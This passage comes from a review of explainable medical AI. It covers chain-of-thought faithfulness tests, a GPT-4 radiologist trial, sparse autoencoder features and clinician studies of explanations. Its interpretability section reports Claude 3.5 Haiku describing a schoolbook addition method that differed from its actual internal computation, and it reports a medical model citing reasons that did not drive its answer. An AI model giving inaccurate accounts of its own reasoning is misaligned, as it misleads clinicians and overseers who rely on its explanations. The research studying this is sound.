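This is weaker evidence against the chains than it seems, because the answer may stay the same when the remaining steps contain enough evidence. The same can happen when developers cover one lung in an image of a patient with pneumonia in both. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that removing single steps cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats information found elsewhere.

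Across all the questions, removing steps lowered average accuracy by one to five percentage points. The researchers reported that removals improved predictions more often than they harmed them, which would suggest that the steps were useless, but they were comparing the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong. That difference was statistically clear only for ChatGPT-5, which had just eight wrong answers to begin with.

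### Editing the reasoning itself

A more direct test alters the chain and leaves the question unchanged. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, applied it to LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, two openly available models that answer questions about medical images. They used about 500 yes-or-no and similar closed questions for each model. A second language model changed one clinical detail in the chain, such as "left" to "right" or "present" to "absent", and worked out which answer the edited chain implied. The researchers then checked whether the original model switched to that answer.

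They inserted the edited chain either in the prompt, as outside evidence, or where the model's own reasoning would be, as if the model had just written it. In the second case, they let the model add only the answer.

| Model | Switched when the edit was outside evidence | Switched when the edit was in its own reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 33.3% | 73.5% |
| MedGemma | 55.9% | 61.6% |

The first method suggests that LLaVA-Med's reasoning has little effect on its answer, while the second suggests that the reasoning usually determines it. The second method is the better test because it reproduces the situation in which the model normally answers. The wording of the prompt also affected the results. LLaVA-Med adopted the edited text's conclusion 34.3% of the time when the prompt called the text "evidence", but only 16.0% of the time when the prompt called it the model's "own earlier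 finding". MedGemma showed no such difference.

These models used their written reasoning for most of the questions tested, but in roughly a quarter to two fifths of cases they gave a different answer from the one the chain implied. Both models were least likely to follow edits that swapped left and right, a distinction that is very important in surgery. The test may also be too easy on some questions. For example, if the question is whether there is a mass, a chain edited to read "there is no mass" practically contains the answer, and the model only has to copy it.

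A model can also rely faithfully on reasoning that has little to do with the patient. Bhowal and colleagues found that both models relied more on the text when a plain grey image of the same size replaced the original. *OpenMedReason* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which five models answered questions with blank images. Accuracy fell by only about 25%, so the models could answer many questions from the wording alone. An automatic judge's scores for the reasoning fell by 30% to 51%. Scores fell most for the parts that described the image or connected it to the answer, and less for the parts that stated general medical knowledge. Correct medical knowledge in a model's reasoning is therefore poor evidence that the model used the image.

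Experts cannot tell whether a model's written reasons explain its answer just by reading them. For *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026), a clinical psychologist rated 48 reasoning chains from a small model on a scale from 1 to 4. Chains scored higher when the model was also given brain-scan information, and the best average score for faithfulness was 2.83. But they repeatedly contained unverified clinical details, and the paper cautions that the higher ratings do not show that the model used the evidence faithfully.

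Barez and colleagues conclude that an untested chain of thought is not enough to explain a model. They accept two arguments in its favour. On hard problems, a model may need the written steps to reach the answer, so the steps are more likely to be part of the computation. A doctor may also find textbook reasons useful for checking a diagnosis, even if the model reached it by recalling a similar case. The danger is that good reasons hide a bad method, which will fail on a patient who only resembles the earlier one.

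### An experiment with 101 radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether written reasons help doctors. They had 101 US radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years' experience, each diagnose the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

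The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without AI. The others saw advice from an early 2024 version of GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation; a list of five possible diagnoses, most likely first, with a short justification for each; or a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct the model's mistakes.

| Advice | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% interval) |
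|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| List of five | 30 | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasons | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Only the group with step-by-step reasons did significantly better than the group without AI. It was also 7.2 points more accurate than the group with a bare diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than the group with the list (3.2 to 16.3). GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

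These differences do not measure the effect of the reasons alone, because asking for reasons also changed GPT-4's diagnoses. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. That extra correct answer could by itself raise the accuracy of radiologists who follow the advice by up to five percentage points, which is most of the 7.2-point difference.

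Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists who saw reasons still had about 1.7 times the odds of a correct diagnosis compared with those who saw only the diagnosis (P = 0.016). But when the researchers looked only at cases in which the advice was equally correct in all three formats, reasons no longer had a significant advantage. In those cases, the radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with reasons and 95.8% with the list. For the diagnosis alone, the paper gives both 89.6% and 77.6%, but the second figure is probably an error, since the paper also gives it for the group without AI.

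The comparison of equally correct cases is the cleaner of the two, but it had little chance of finding a modest effect. The percentages fit a subset of only eight cases, and nearly everyone with AI got those right. The researchers add that this subset excludes cases where the advice made a larger difference. When they adjusted instead for the time each radiologist took and the length of the advice and answers, the advantage of step-by-step output over a bare diagnosis shrank to 2.5 points. That adjustment may remove part of a real benefit, since reasons take up space and time to read. Together, the results support giving radiologists GPT-4's step-by-step output instead of its bare diagnosis, but they don't establish how much the written reasons themselves contributed.

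### What the readers did with wrong advice

A model's written reasons should help a doctor most when its diagnosis is wrong, because the doctor can notice the faulty step. Spitzer and colleagues counted how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's, using the first diagnosis when GPT-4 gave a list.

| GPT-4's diagnosis | GPT-4's explanation | Bare diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasons |
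|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw the list followed wrong advice far more often than those who did not. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options seems complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth. They did not test this explanation.

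They also conclude that step-by-step reasons help doctors to identify errors. Their figures support this when reasons are compared with the list, but not when they are compared with a bare diagnosis, because radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses just as often without reasons. Reasons and a bare diagnosis differed most clearly when the diagnosis was right but the explanation was wrong. Radiologists given step-by-step reasons then followed the advice 94.0% of the time. The diagnosis they followed was correct, but this is little evidence that they checked each step.

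The comparison is also uneven because GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in each format, and some wrong diagnoses are easier to spot than others. It was wrong in four cases when it gave reasons, five when it gave only a diagnosis and seven when it gave the list. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes than this version of GPT-4, but the remaining ones might be harder to catch.

The experiment measured how useful GPT-4's reasons were, but did not test whether they were faithful to how the model reached its answer. Reasons that only justified an answer the model had already reached could have produced the same gain, as long as they pointed the radiologists to the right part of the scan.

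### Looking inside the model

Some differences between a model's written reasons and its computation cannot be detected by reading the text. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers traced the model's internal values and found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, carrying the one.

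A sparse autoencoder is a tool for making such inner values readable. A layer of a network describes its input with a long list of numbers, x, and each number usually takes part in representing many different things. The autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites x as a longer list of features, z, most of which are zero for any one input. It then tries to rebuild x from them. In the version used for *SCALE* (2026), a study of cancer slides, the two steps are:

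z = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Here x̂ is the rebuilt list, and training sets the W's and b's by minimising

(distance between x and x̂)² + λ × sum of the values in z

The second term makes the autoencoder use as few features as it can. Suppose a layer has just two values, which are (3, 4) for a certain piece of tissue. The autoencoder could rebuild them from two features, as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with strengths that total 7. If it has also learned a feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8), it can use that alone, as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with a strength of 5. The penalty is lower for the single feature, which might stand for one recognisable thing. The review *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* describes other versions that instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

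TCAV, the concept test for image models, needs examples of a concept before it can look for the matching direction. A sparse autoencoder finds directions, called features, without labels, so it can find concepts nobody thought to test for, but someone must then work out what each feature means. An early one for chest X-rays, in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024), had features for bowel obstruction, deep brain stimulators and piercings.

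### Features of a radiology model

In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) studied MAIRA-2, a language model that drafts chest X-ray reports. Their autoencoder had 16,384 features, too many for people to label, so they had GPT-4o describe each feature from 50 examples. They tested each description by having a language model use it to predict which of up to 200 other examples would activate the feature.

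Only 288 features, or 1.8%, had a description that predicted well, with a score above 0.75 out of 1. For 46%, the score was below 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The clear features included ones for chest tubes, a twisted or calcified aorta, and the word "however" in a report. GPT-4o had only the text accompanying the X-rays, so it could have missed features that respond to something in the image.

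If a feature represents fluid around the lung, strengthening it should make the model report more fluid and change nothing else. Bouzid and colleagues tested this on 7,906 X-ray studies. For the most successful feature, only 11.3% of reports showed the intended change and no others. Across all features, nothing changed in about 35% of cases, and unintended changes were more common than intended ones. Strengthening a feature labelled as telephoning a doctor about urgent findings added a mention of a collapsed lung to one report. A label can therefore predict when a feature is active and still be a poor guide to how the feature affects the report.

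### Features of pathology models

A study of prostate cancer gives stronger evidence that named features affect a model's output. Pathologists grade this cancer by the shapes of its glands, assigning areas to Gleason pattern 3, 4 or 5. In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) trained a 2,048-feature autoencoder on biopsies. They then trained it further on 812 tissue samples in which three pathologists had outlined shapes such as cribriform glands, which have sieve-like holes. This linked 69 features to six named shapes.

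A separate network reads all 2,048 features and predicts the Gleason patterns. When the researchers set the named features for a pattern to zero, the network made 49% to 98% fewer predictions of that pattern. Removing random sets of unnamed features, matched for size and activity, had less effect in all 20 trials. This well-controlled deletion test shows that the grading depends on the named features. But where the drop was smallest, about half the predictions remained, so the network could also recognise the pattern from unnamed features. A pathologist who looks only at the named features would not see that evidence.

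The names remained fairly accurate on new material. The features for cribriform glands detected them in biopsies from another hospital without retraining, with an area under the curve of 0.849. This matters because retraining an autoencoder from a different random start can produce different features, as Zafeiriou and colleagues note. In their repeated runs, five of the six shapes kept their accuracy.

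In these projects, clinicians have mostly supplied the labels. Pathologists drew outlines for the Gleason features before the features had names, and were not judging them. Language models named the features of MAIRA-2 and those in Wesp, Holland and colleagues' (2026) *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, where ten features recovered up to 87.8% of a medical image model's performance on later tasks. A radiologist might well reject some of the names the language models chose.

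Researchers can also check features against a biological measurement. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) compares features from 11 image models with maps of 52 cell types, based on gene activity in the same tissue. In the best models, one group of features matched the map of the pancreas's hormone-producing cells with a correlation of about 0.7. For mast cells and some other immune cells, no model had a matching group of features.

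## Do clinicians find explanations clear, accurate and useful?

Clinicians who try explanations usually rate them as clear and useful. Most of these ratings come from small studies, and few researchers have checked whether the clinicians understood the explanations correctly. Many explanation methods are never shown to clinicians. Mesinovic and Zhu (2026), in *Clinical XAI*, reviewed 97 studies of explanations for clinical risk prediction and found that only a minority involved clinicians in validating the explanations.

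### What researchers have studied

In May 2024, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues searched five databases and found 274 healthcare papers that looked like user studies of explainable AI. After reading them, they excluded 84 that had no user study, 39 in which nobody had evaluated the explanation, 19 in which researchers had simulated the AI, and 18 whose participants lacked the relevant knowledge. After some smaller exclusions, 82 studies remained.

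Ud Din and colleagues limited their review to medical images and found 51 studies, 37 of which used attributions such as heat maps. The median study had ten clinicians. The reviewers rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias, 13 a moderate risk and 8 a low risk, but these ratings total 52, one more than the number of studies. They rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk, however well designed it was.

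They then sorted the results by outcome, counting only studies that had measured the outcome explicitly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

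Explanations look very successful in this table, except on safety, but "positive" has several meanings. For preference, it means only that clinicians had a clear favourite. For understanding and trust, it can mean that clinicians gave high ratings in one of the 20 studies, out of 51, that had no comparison condition.

Some improvements in clinicians' decisions have been attributed to the explanation when they came from the AI's advice. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The review lists the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among its positive effects, but 5.2 of those six percentage points came with the prediction alone. The remaining 0.8 points were not statistically significant, as the review later notes.

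All 22 studies counted for usefulness found explanations useful, but the count is incomplete. It leaves out a study in which ten radiologists evaluated heat maps for prostate scans and, according to the same review, reported no clinical utility. Each study also counts once, so a survey of 97 clinicians carries no more weight than a test with four.

### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians nearly always say they want explanations when asked directly. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. The format they rated highest was a box drawn around the abnormality together with a written report.

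Interviews give a better idea of what clinicians expect an explanation to do. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten doctors at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The intensive-care doctors imagined receiving an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about. The emergency doctors imagined a patient who looked well but whom the model ranked as urgent.

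The doctors saw explanations mainly as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which inputs had produced the prediction, to compare them with their own judgement. They also wanted to know how certain the model was and what information it lacked. They would accept a less accurate model if they knew why it was less accurate. They liked examples of similar patients for diagnosis but not for emergencies, when they have little time. Some asked which changes over time had influenced the prediction. Attributions for single readings do not show this.

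*Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined the Toronto interviews with later studies. Of 16 articles about explanation, 14 stressed explanations produced after model building, four mentioned the model's own structure or reliability, and three mentioned the data and how developers had processed it. Interest was strongest in explanations of single predictions, especially those showing which inputs had mattered.

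These counts are weak evidence that clinicians care little about the data, because they show the number of articles in which a topic came up, not the number of clinicians who considered it important. Clinicians who have just seen a list of inputs next to a prediction will also tend to talk about that list. At the Geneva workshops, where the first questions were open, participants often raised the nature of the data. Three of the 14 articles also included developers or people from other industries, although the reviewers had meant to exclude their views. One of these three was the source of several of the review's quotations, including a request for help identifying a model's "decision boundaries", which sounds more like a developer's need than a nurse's.

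Developers can provide some of what clinicians ask for by testing the model, without an explanation method. Liu and colleagues list the certainty of the prediction, the model's sensitivity and specificity, and the conditions under which it fails, all of which can be measured this way. Chapagai and colleagues' X-ray study supports the request for certainty, because the network's confidence separated correct findings from false alarms better than its heat maps did. Not all clinicians want an explanation for every prediction. Some said they would look into the model's logic only when a result surprised them. One doctor was willing to go without seeing the inputs behind each prediction, as long as doctors knew what the model was based on.

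More recent interviews show that the need for explanation varies with the task. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed critical-care staff in Australia. Six participants linked the need for explanation to the complexity of the patient's condition or of the decision. One nurse thought that a prediction about when a bed will become free needs less explanation than a diagnosis of pneumonia, which staff might confuse with chronic lung disease. Two participants thought that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do.

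*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on the system's output, while the experts talked more about technical characteristics and performance figures. Clinicians interviewed by Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) were generally positive about AI tools but worried about how the tools would fit into their work and affect their relationships with patients, neither of which a better explanation method would resolve.

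### Attributions, counterfactuals and rules

Brown and colleagues, whose three displays for a ward model appeared earlier, ran the largest recent comparison of explanation types for patient records. They recruited nurses and physicians from two US university health systems. Of the 62 who started the survey, 39 finished it.

Each participant worked through five patients the model had flagged as likely to deteriorate. Participants first chose the five measurements they considered most important. They then saw an attribution, a counterfactual and a rule in random order, and could revise their choice after each. They also rated their agreement with statements, such as that the explanation had increased their trust in the prediction, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

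| Average per explanation | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Was itself understandable | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the participant's ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions scored highest on every measure. The differences were statistically significant after adjustment for display order and other factors, but they were small, at about a fifth of a point. Clinicians' average ratings for all three types of explanation fell between neutral and "agree somewhat". When clinicians rated each type overall at the end of the survey, attributions no longer scored significantly higher on trust or understanding, though clinicians still considered them the most influential.

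The design also favoured attributions. The attribution display showed the five highest-scoring inputs plus any others that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule, so it never showed fewer inputs than the other two displays. Participants had to choose the five most important measurements, which closely matches a list of at least five important inputs. Part of the advantage in changed rankings may therefore come from the task rather than from a better understanding of the patient.

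The study cannot show how clinicians respond to a doubtful prediction. The researchers built the cases from real records in the top 5% of predicted risk, altered some values to raise the risk further, and had a specialist confirm that the patients seemed to be at high risk. Participants could therefore agree with the model every time. The study also did not include a version without an explanation.

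Eighteen of the 39 participants wanted to see several types of explanation together, and most wanted them short. Thirty preferred attributions that showed only the top few inputs to a complete list. Physicians considered explanations more important after using them, while nurses' views did not change. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses follow set protocols more often, so the reason for an alarm is less likely to change what they do.

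Interviews with heart specialists produced a similar ranking. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and one internist a random forest's prediction, based on seven laboratory values, that a patient's heart failure was about to worsen. Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first, and ten ranked the anchor rule last. They liked the quick overview they got from SHAP's coloured bars. Ten complained that the rule told them little of clinical relevance, often because they considered it obvious.

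### Why other studies favour counterfactuals

The largest study in Ud Din and colleagues' review reached a different conclusion after randomly assigning 118 people to see one of three kinds of explanation for an image classifier's predictions: generated counterfactual images, LIME, or layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network to the pixels. People who saw the counterfactuals reported significantly better understanding, more trust and more satisfaction than those who saw either of the other two.

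The reviewers describe this as the strongest evidence for explanations based on examples. It was a careful experiment, with random assignment and a sample size calculated in advance. But the 118 participants were not medical experts, and the review was supposed to include only studies in which clinicians evaluated the explanations. The reviewers still counted them in their total of 861 clinicians.

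*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report, summarises a study that compared physicians with people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations that described causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals than the physicians were. Lay people may therefore like counterfactuals more than doctors do, which would explain part of the conflict.

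The type of data may explain another part. An attribution for a patient record identifies a measurement that clinicians already understand, such as lactate, whereas a heat map only marks a region of the image. Studies of clinicians reading images are consistent with this, but they are very small. In one, five gastroenterologists preferred explanations that used medical concepts over gradient-based heat maps.

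Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, argue that the right type of explanation depends on its purpose. An attribution may be enough to communicate a risk, they say, but a doctor who has to justify an intervention needs a counterfactual or an account of the mechanism. The counterfactual would have to be about the patient, whereas Brown and Haas tested counterfactuals about the model.

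### The effect of the format

Studies that compare types of explanation usually compare formats too. Haas and colleagues presented SHAP as a bar chart, the counterfactuals as a table of numbers and the anchor as a sentence, so participants who preferred SHAP may have just preferred a chart.

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) examined the effects of content and format separately. Members of the public and medical students saw explanations of predictions from QCancer, a tool that estimates a person's risk of cancer. The explanations used either SHAP, shown as a chart, or a simpler method called Occlusion-1, shown as a chart or as text. Participants said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more. But when the researchers compared each Occlusion-1 format separately with the SHAP chart, only the text version did better, so participants probably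 preferred the text format rather than Occlusion-1 itself.

Adding text to SHAP also seems to help. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* describes an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products before operations. They rated a decision-support system that gave its recommendation alone, with a SHAP chart, or with a SHAP chart and a clinical interpretation. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that they would like to use the system frequently was 2.97 for the recommendation alone, 3.63 with the SHAP chart, and 4.08 with both the chart and the interpretation.

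This study included a version without an explanation, so it is better evidence than most that clinicians value explanations. However, a clinical interpretation can also add medical knowledge that the model did not use, and clinicians may have given higher approval because of that knowledge.

### Feeling informed and being informed

A clinician can find an explanation clear and still misunderstand it. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study that measured how well 27 ophthalmologists understood six types of explanation output and asked them how well they thought they understood each one. Their actual understanding varied significantly between the types and was often worse than they believed. This is a serious problem for the evidence on understanding, because many of the 25 positive results in the review's table rest on clinicians' own ratings.

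The interviews with heart specialists show how such misunderstandings arise. Fourteen of the 15 commented positively on how SHAP improved their understanding of the prediction. Yet seven were unsure at some point what the chart meant, and one said they did not know what a SHAP value was. The interviewers then explained it, but staff in a busy clinic would often have nobody to ask.

Nine of the 15 also responded positively when asked what the SHAP chart conveyed about the accuracy or reliability of the prediction. But SHAP values add up in the same way whether the prediction is right or wrong. One cardiologist would have used the chart to decide on medication doses, and six participants thought the counterfactuals could help them choose treatments. Haas and colleagues caution that the counterfactuals were hypothetical scenarios, not validated treatment advice. The participants were nevertheless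 drawing conclusions about the patient's illness from a description of the model.

In a study of breast cancer diagnosis, 28 clinicians found explanations harder to understand as they became more detailed, and the added detail did not increase their trust in the system. The explanations started with the model's confidence, and more detailed versions added maps of the tumour's location. Ud Din and colleagues rated the study as having a low risk of bias.

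Clinicians also reject explanations, although less often. The ten radiologists who judged the prostate maps found them hard to interpret and said that poor localisation reduced their trust. The review lists nine attribution methods for that study, including SHAP, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, so their verdict was not a reaction to one bad algorithm. In a different study, seven radiologists favourably rated interactive, concept-based explanations for the same kind of scan. Both groups were small and they used different systems, so the contrast is suggestive at most.

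### Why approval cannot establish faithfulness

The radiologists may have complained because the maps misrepresented what the networks used, or because the networks relied on areas outside the lesion and the maps correctly highlighted them. Ratings, whether poor or good, don't show whether a map accurately represents what the network used.

Two models could each give the same ward patient a 40% risk of needing intensive care. One might rely on the patient's lactate level and the other on the time of the blood test, which helps predict risk because doctors tend to order tests at night when they are worried.

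| What the model relies on | What the display lists | Faithful? | Convincing to a clinician? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate level | Lactate level | Yes | Yes |
| Time of the test | Lactate level | No | Yes |
| Time of the test | Time of the test | Yes | Probably not |

In the first two rows, the clinician sees the same patient, risk and display, so they have no basis for rating the two explanations differently, even though only one correctly describes its model. Asking more clinicians, or more experienced ones, does not help, because they cannot see the model's computation either. In the third row, the display reveals a fault in the model, but a hospital that kept only the displays its doctors liked would discard it.

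Clinicians can judge whether an explanation agrees with their own view of the case, which is its plausibility, and the interviews suggest that they do. Ten of Haas and colleagues' 15 participants praised SHAP because it matched their clinical reasoning. One cardiologist approved of seeing NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, at the top of the chart because they would have guessed the same. A senior doctor quoted in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* preferred one of two explanation methods because "it fits with my ground truth". Seven participants in that study wanted explanations to fit their way of thinking about a case, while four valued plausible explanations that could either support or challenge their view.

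Such agreement is reassuring only if the explanation is faithful. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, the study of language models discussed earlier, reports an unfaithful explanation in a case involving DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition. The model cited both heart defects and unusual physical features present from birth, but only the heart defects had influenced its answer. A doctor would probably accept either reason, because the syndrome can cause both.

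Changing a display in the way clinicians ask can make an explanation more plausible without making it more faithful to the model. Some of the heart specialists wanted SHAP charts to include the normal range for each measurement. This would make the charts easier to use, but it would also encourage clinicians to attribute a high risk to abnormal values, as the healthcare workers who used the diabetes dashboard did, whether or not the model treats those values as abnormal.

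Mattioli and Pelillo criticise evaluations that treat satisfaction or perceived plausibility as a measure of trust. They argue that trust has to be justified, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation can produce misplaced confidence. A 2026 experiment on skin disease suggests that this could easily happen to people without medical training. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that they found a language model's explanations more convincing when the explanations were vague or generic.

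Clinicians' ratings are still the right evidence for whether a chart is confusing, a rule states the obvious, or nurses and physicians need different information. To measure understanding, researchers can ask clinicians to predict how the model's output would change if a patient's lactate were normal, then compare their predictions with the model's actual output. Researchers could also test whether ratings depend on faithfulness to the model by secretly including explanations they know to be false, such as heat maps from a network with random weights. If clinicians rated these as highly as the real explanations, their ratings would be little evidence that the real ones were faithful.

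## Do explanations improve clinical decisions?

Clinicians can like an explanation that does not improve their decisions, so researchers have to compare clinicians who receive a model's advice and an explanation with clinicians who receive the advice alone. In most studies that made this comparison, the advice improved clinicians' accuracy and the explanation added little or no measurable improvement. The few reported gains came mainly from explanations that marked or named something to look for in an image.

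### Why the comparison has to be with advice alone

Let A be clinicians' accuracy without AI, B their accuracy with a model's advice, and C their accuracy with the advice and an explanation. Then:

C − A = (B − A) + (C − B)

A study that compares explained advice with no AI measures only the combined effect of the advice and the explanation. Suppose a model's advice raises doctors' accuracy from 70% to 78%, and its developers attach a picture of random coloured blotches to every prediction. Doctors who ignore the blotches will still score 78%, and the eight-point gain will look like a benefit of "explainable AI". For this reason, the EEG study by Barnett and colleagues, in which accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, cannot separate the two effects.

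A comparison with advice alone can also mislead if anything else differs between the two conditions. In the radiology trial by Spitzer and colleagues, asking the language model for reasons also changed its diagnoses. If clinicians always see the explained version second, they have had more practice when they use it. And if only the explained version shows the model's confidence, seeing the confidence may account for any benefit.

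### Brain tumours

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, the study described earlier, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on MRI scans. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when the surgeons saw a model's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map (P = 0.35 for the second increase). Over all 875 readings, the prediction produced about 45 more correct grades and the heat map about seven more.

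The model alone was 88.0% accurate, so surgeons who copied its answers would have done about as well as these surgeons did with its help. To do much better, they would have had to recognise when the model was wrong, and the heat maps evidently did little to help them do so.

### Melanoma

An explanation has more room to help when clinicians using AI are still less accurate than the model alone. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case. The model looks for features that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or white lines, and reports melanoma if it finds at least two that are typical of it. Its explanation names the features and outlines them on the image.

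In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles first without AI, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and an explanation. Their average balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and moles, was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the diagnosis and 73.2% with the explanation added. The 0.9-point gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant (P = 0.34). With explanations, 52 clinicians did better than with the diagnosis alone, 34 did worse and 30 did the same.

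The explanations did change some decisions. Clinicians agreed with the model on 77.1% of images when they saw only its diagnosis and on 79.5% when they also saw the explanation, a significant difference. But they agreed more often with its wrong diagnoses too, at 67.9% compared with 63.0%, although that difference could be due to chance. The model was right on about 81% of test images, which allows a rough calculation for 1,000 images:

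| | Diagnosis alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, clinician agrees (out of 810) | 651 | 666 |
| Model wrong, clinician disagrees (out of 190) | 70 | 61 |
| Correct diagnoses | 721 | 727 |

Clinicians gained 15 correct diagnoses by accepting more good advice and lost nine by accepting more bad advice, a net gain of six. An explanation that makes a model more persuasive in general will produce only a small net gain like this one. To produce a large gain, the explanation has to be more persuasive when the model is right than when it is wrong.

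With explanations, clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12% and their trust in the model's decisions by about 18%, although their diagnoses were barely more accurate. The explanations may not account for all of these increases, because the version with explanations also showed the model's certainty and the plain version did not.

### A second melanoma study

The same group found a significant benefit a year later. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested an improved version of the model with 76 dermatologists while tracking their eye movements. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images with the model's diagnosis alone, then the same 16 at least two weeks later with explanations. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013).

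The researchers suggest several reasons why this result differs from the earlier one. The new model was more accurate and showed only its highest-confidence explanation, whereas the older one listed every feature it had detected, including doubtful ones. The dermatologists also only had to diagnose, while participants in the first study had to rate their confidence and trust for each image.

However, the explanations always came second, and no group saw the plain diagnoses twice. The researchers argue that doctors rarely remember medical images they have seen, citing radiology studies. This makes it less likely that the dermatologists recalled individual moles, but they could still have improved at the task or got more used to working with the model. A gain of 2.8 points is less than half an image per dermatologist, so a small practice effect could account for much of it.

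The eye tracking shows that the dermatologists examined the screen more closely in the second phase. When they agreed with the model, they fixed their eyes on an average of 16.7 points per image with explanations and 14.2 without. When they disagreed, they averaged 22.7 with explanations and 19.6 without. Some of the extra fixations would have been on the explanation itself. If the rest came from a more careful look at the mole, any prompt to look again might have helped as much.

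### How much the small differences can tell

The effect sizes in the three studies are compatible, although the P values make the studies seem to conflict. The intervals in this table are approximate and were calculated from the reported differences and P values, assuming that Jin and colleagues used a paired t-test, as both melanoma studies did.

| Study | Advice alone | Advice with explanation | Difference in points (95% interval) |
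|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours | 87.7% | 88.5% | 0.8 (−0.9 to 2.5) |
| Melanoma, 2024 | 72.3% | 73.2% | 0.9 (−1.0 to 2.8) |
| Melanoma, 2025 | 79.9% | 82.7% | 2.8 (0.6 to 5.0) |

All three results are consistent with a true gain of one or two points. The first two studies make a gain of more than three points unlikely for the explanations they tested.

Most studies are too small to detect an effect of this size. For a comparison in which each clinician works under both conditions, the number of clinicians needed for an 80% chance of a significant result is roughly:

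n = 7.84 / d²

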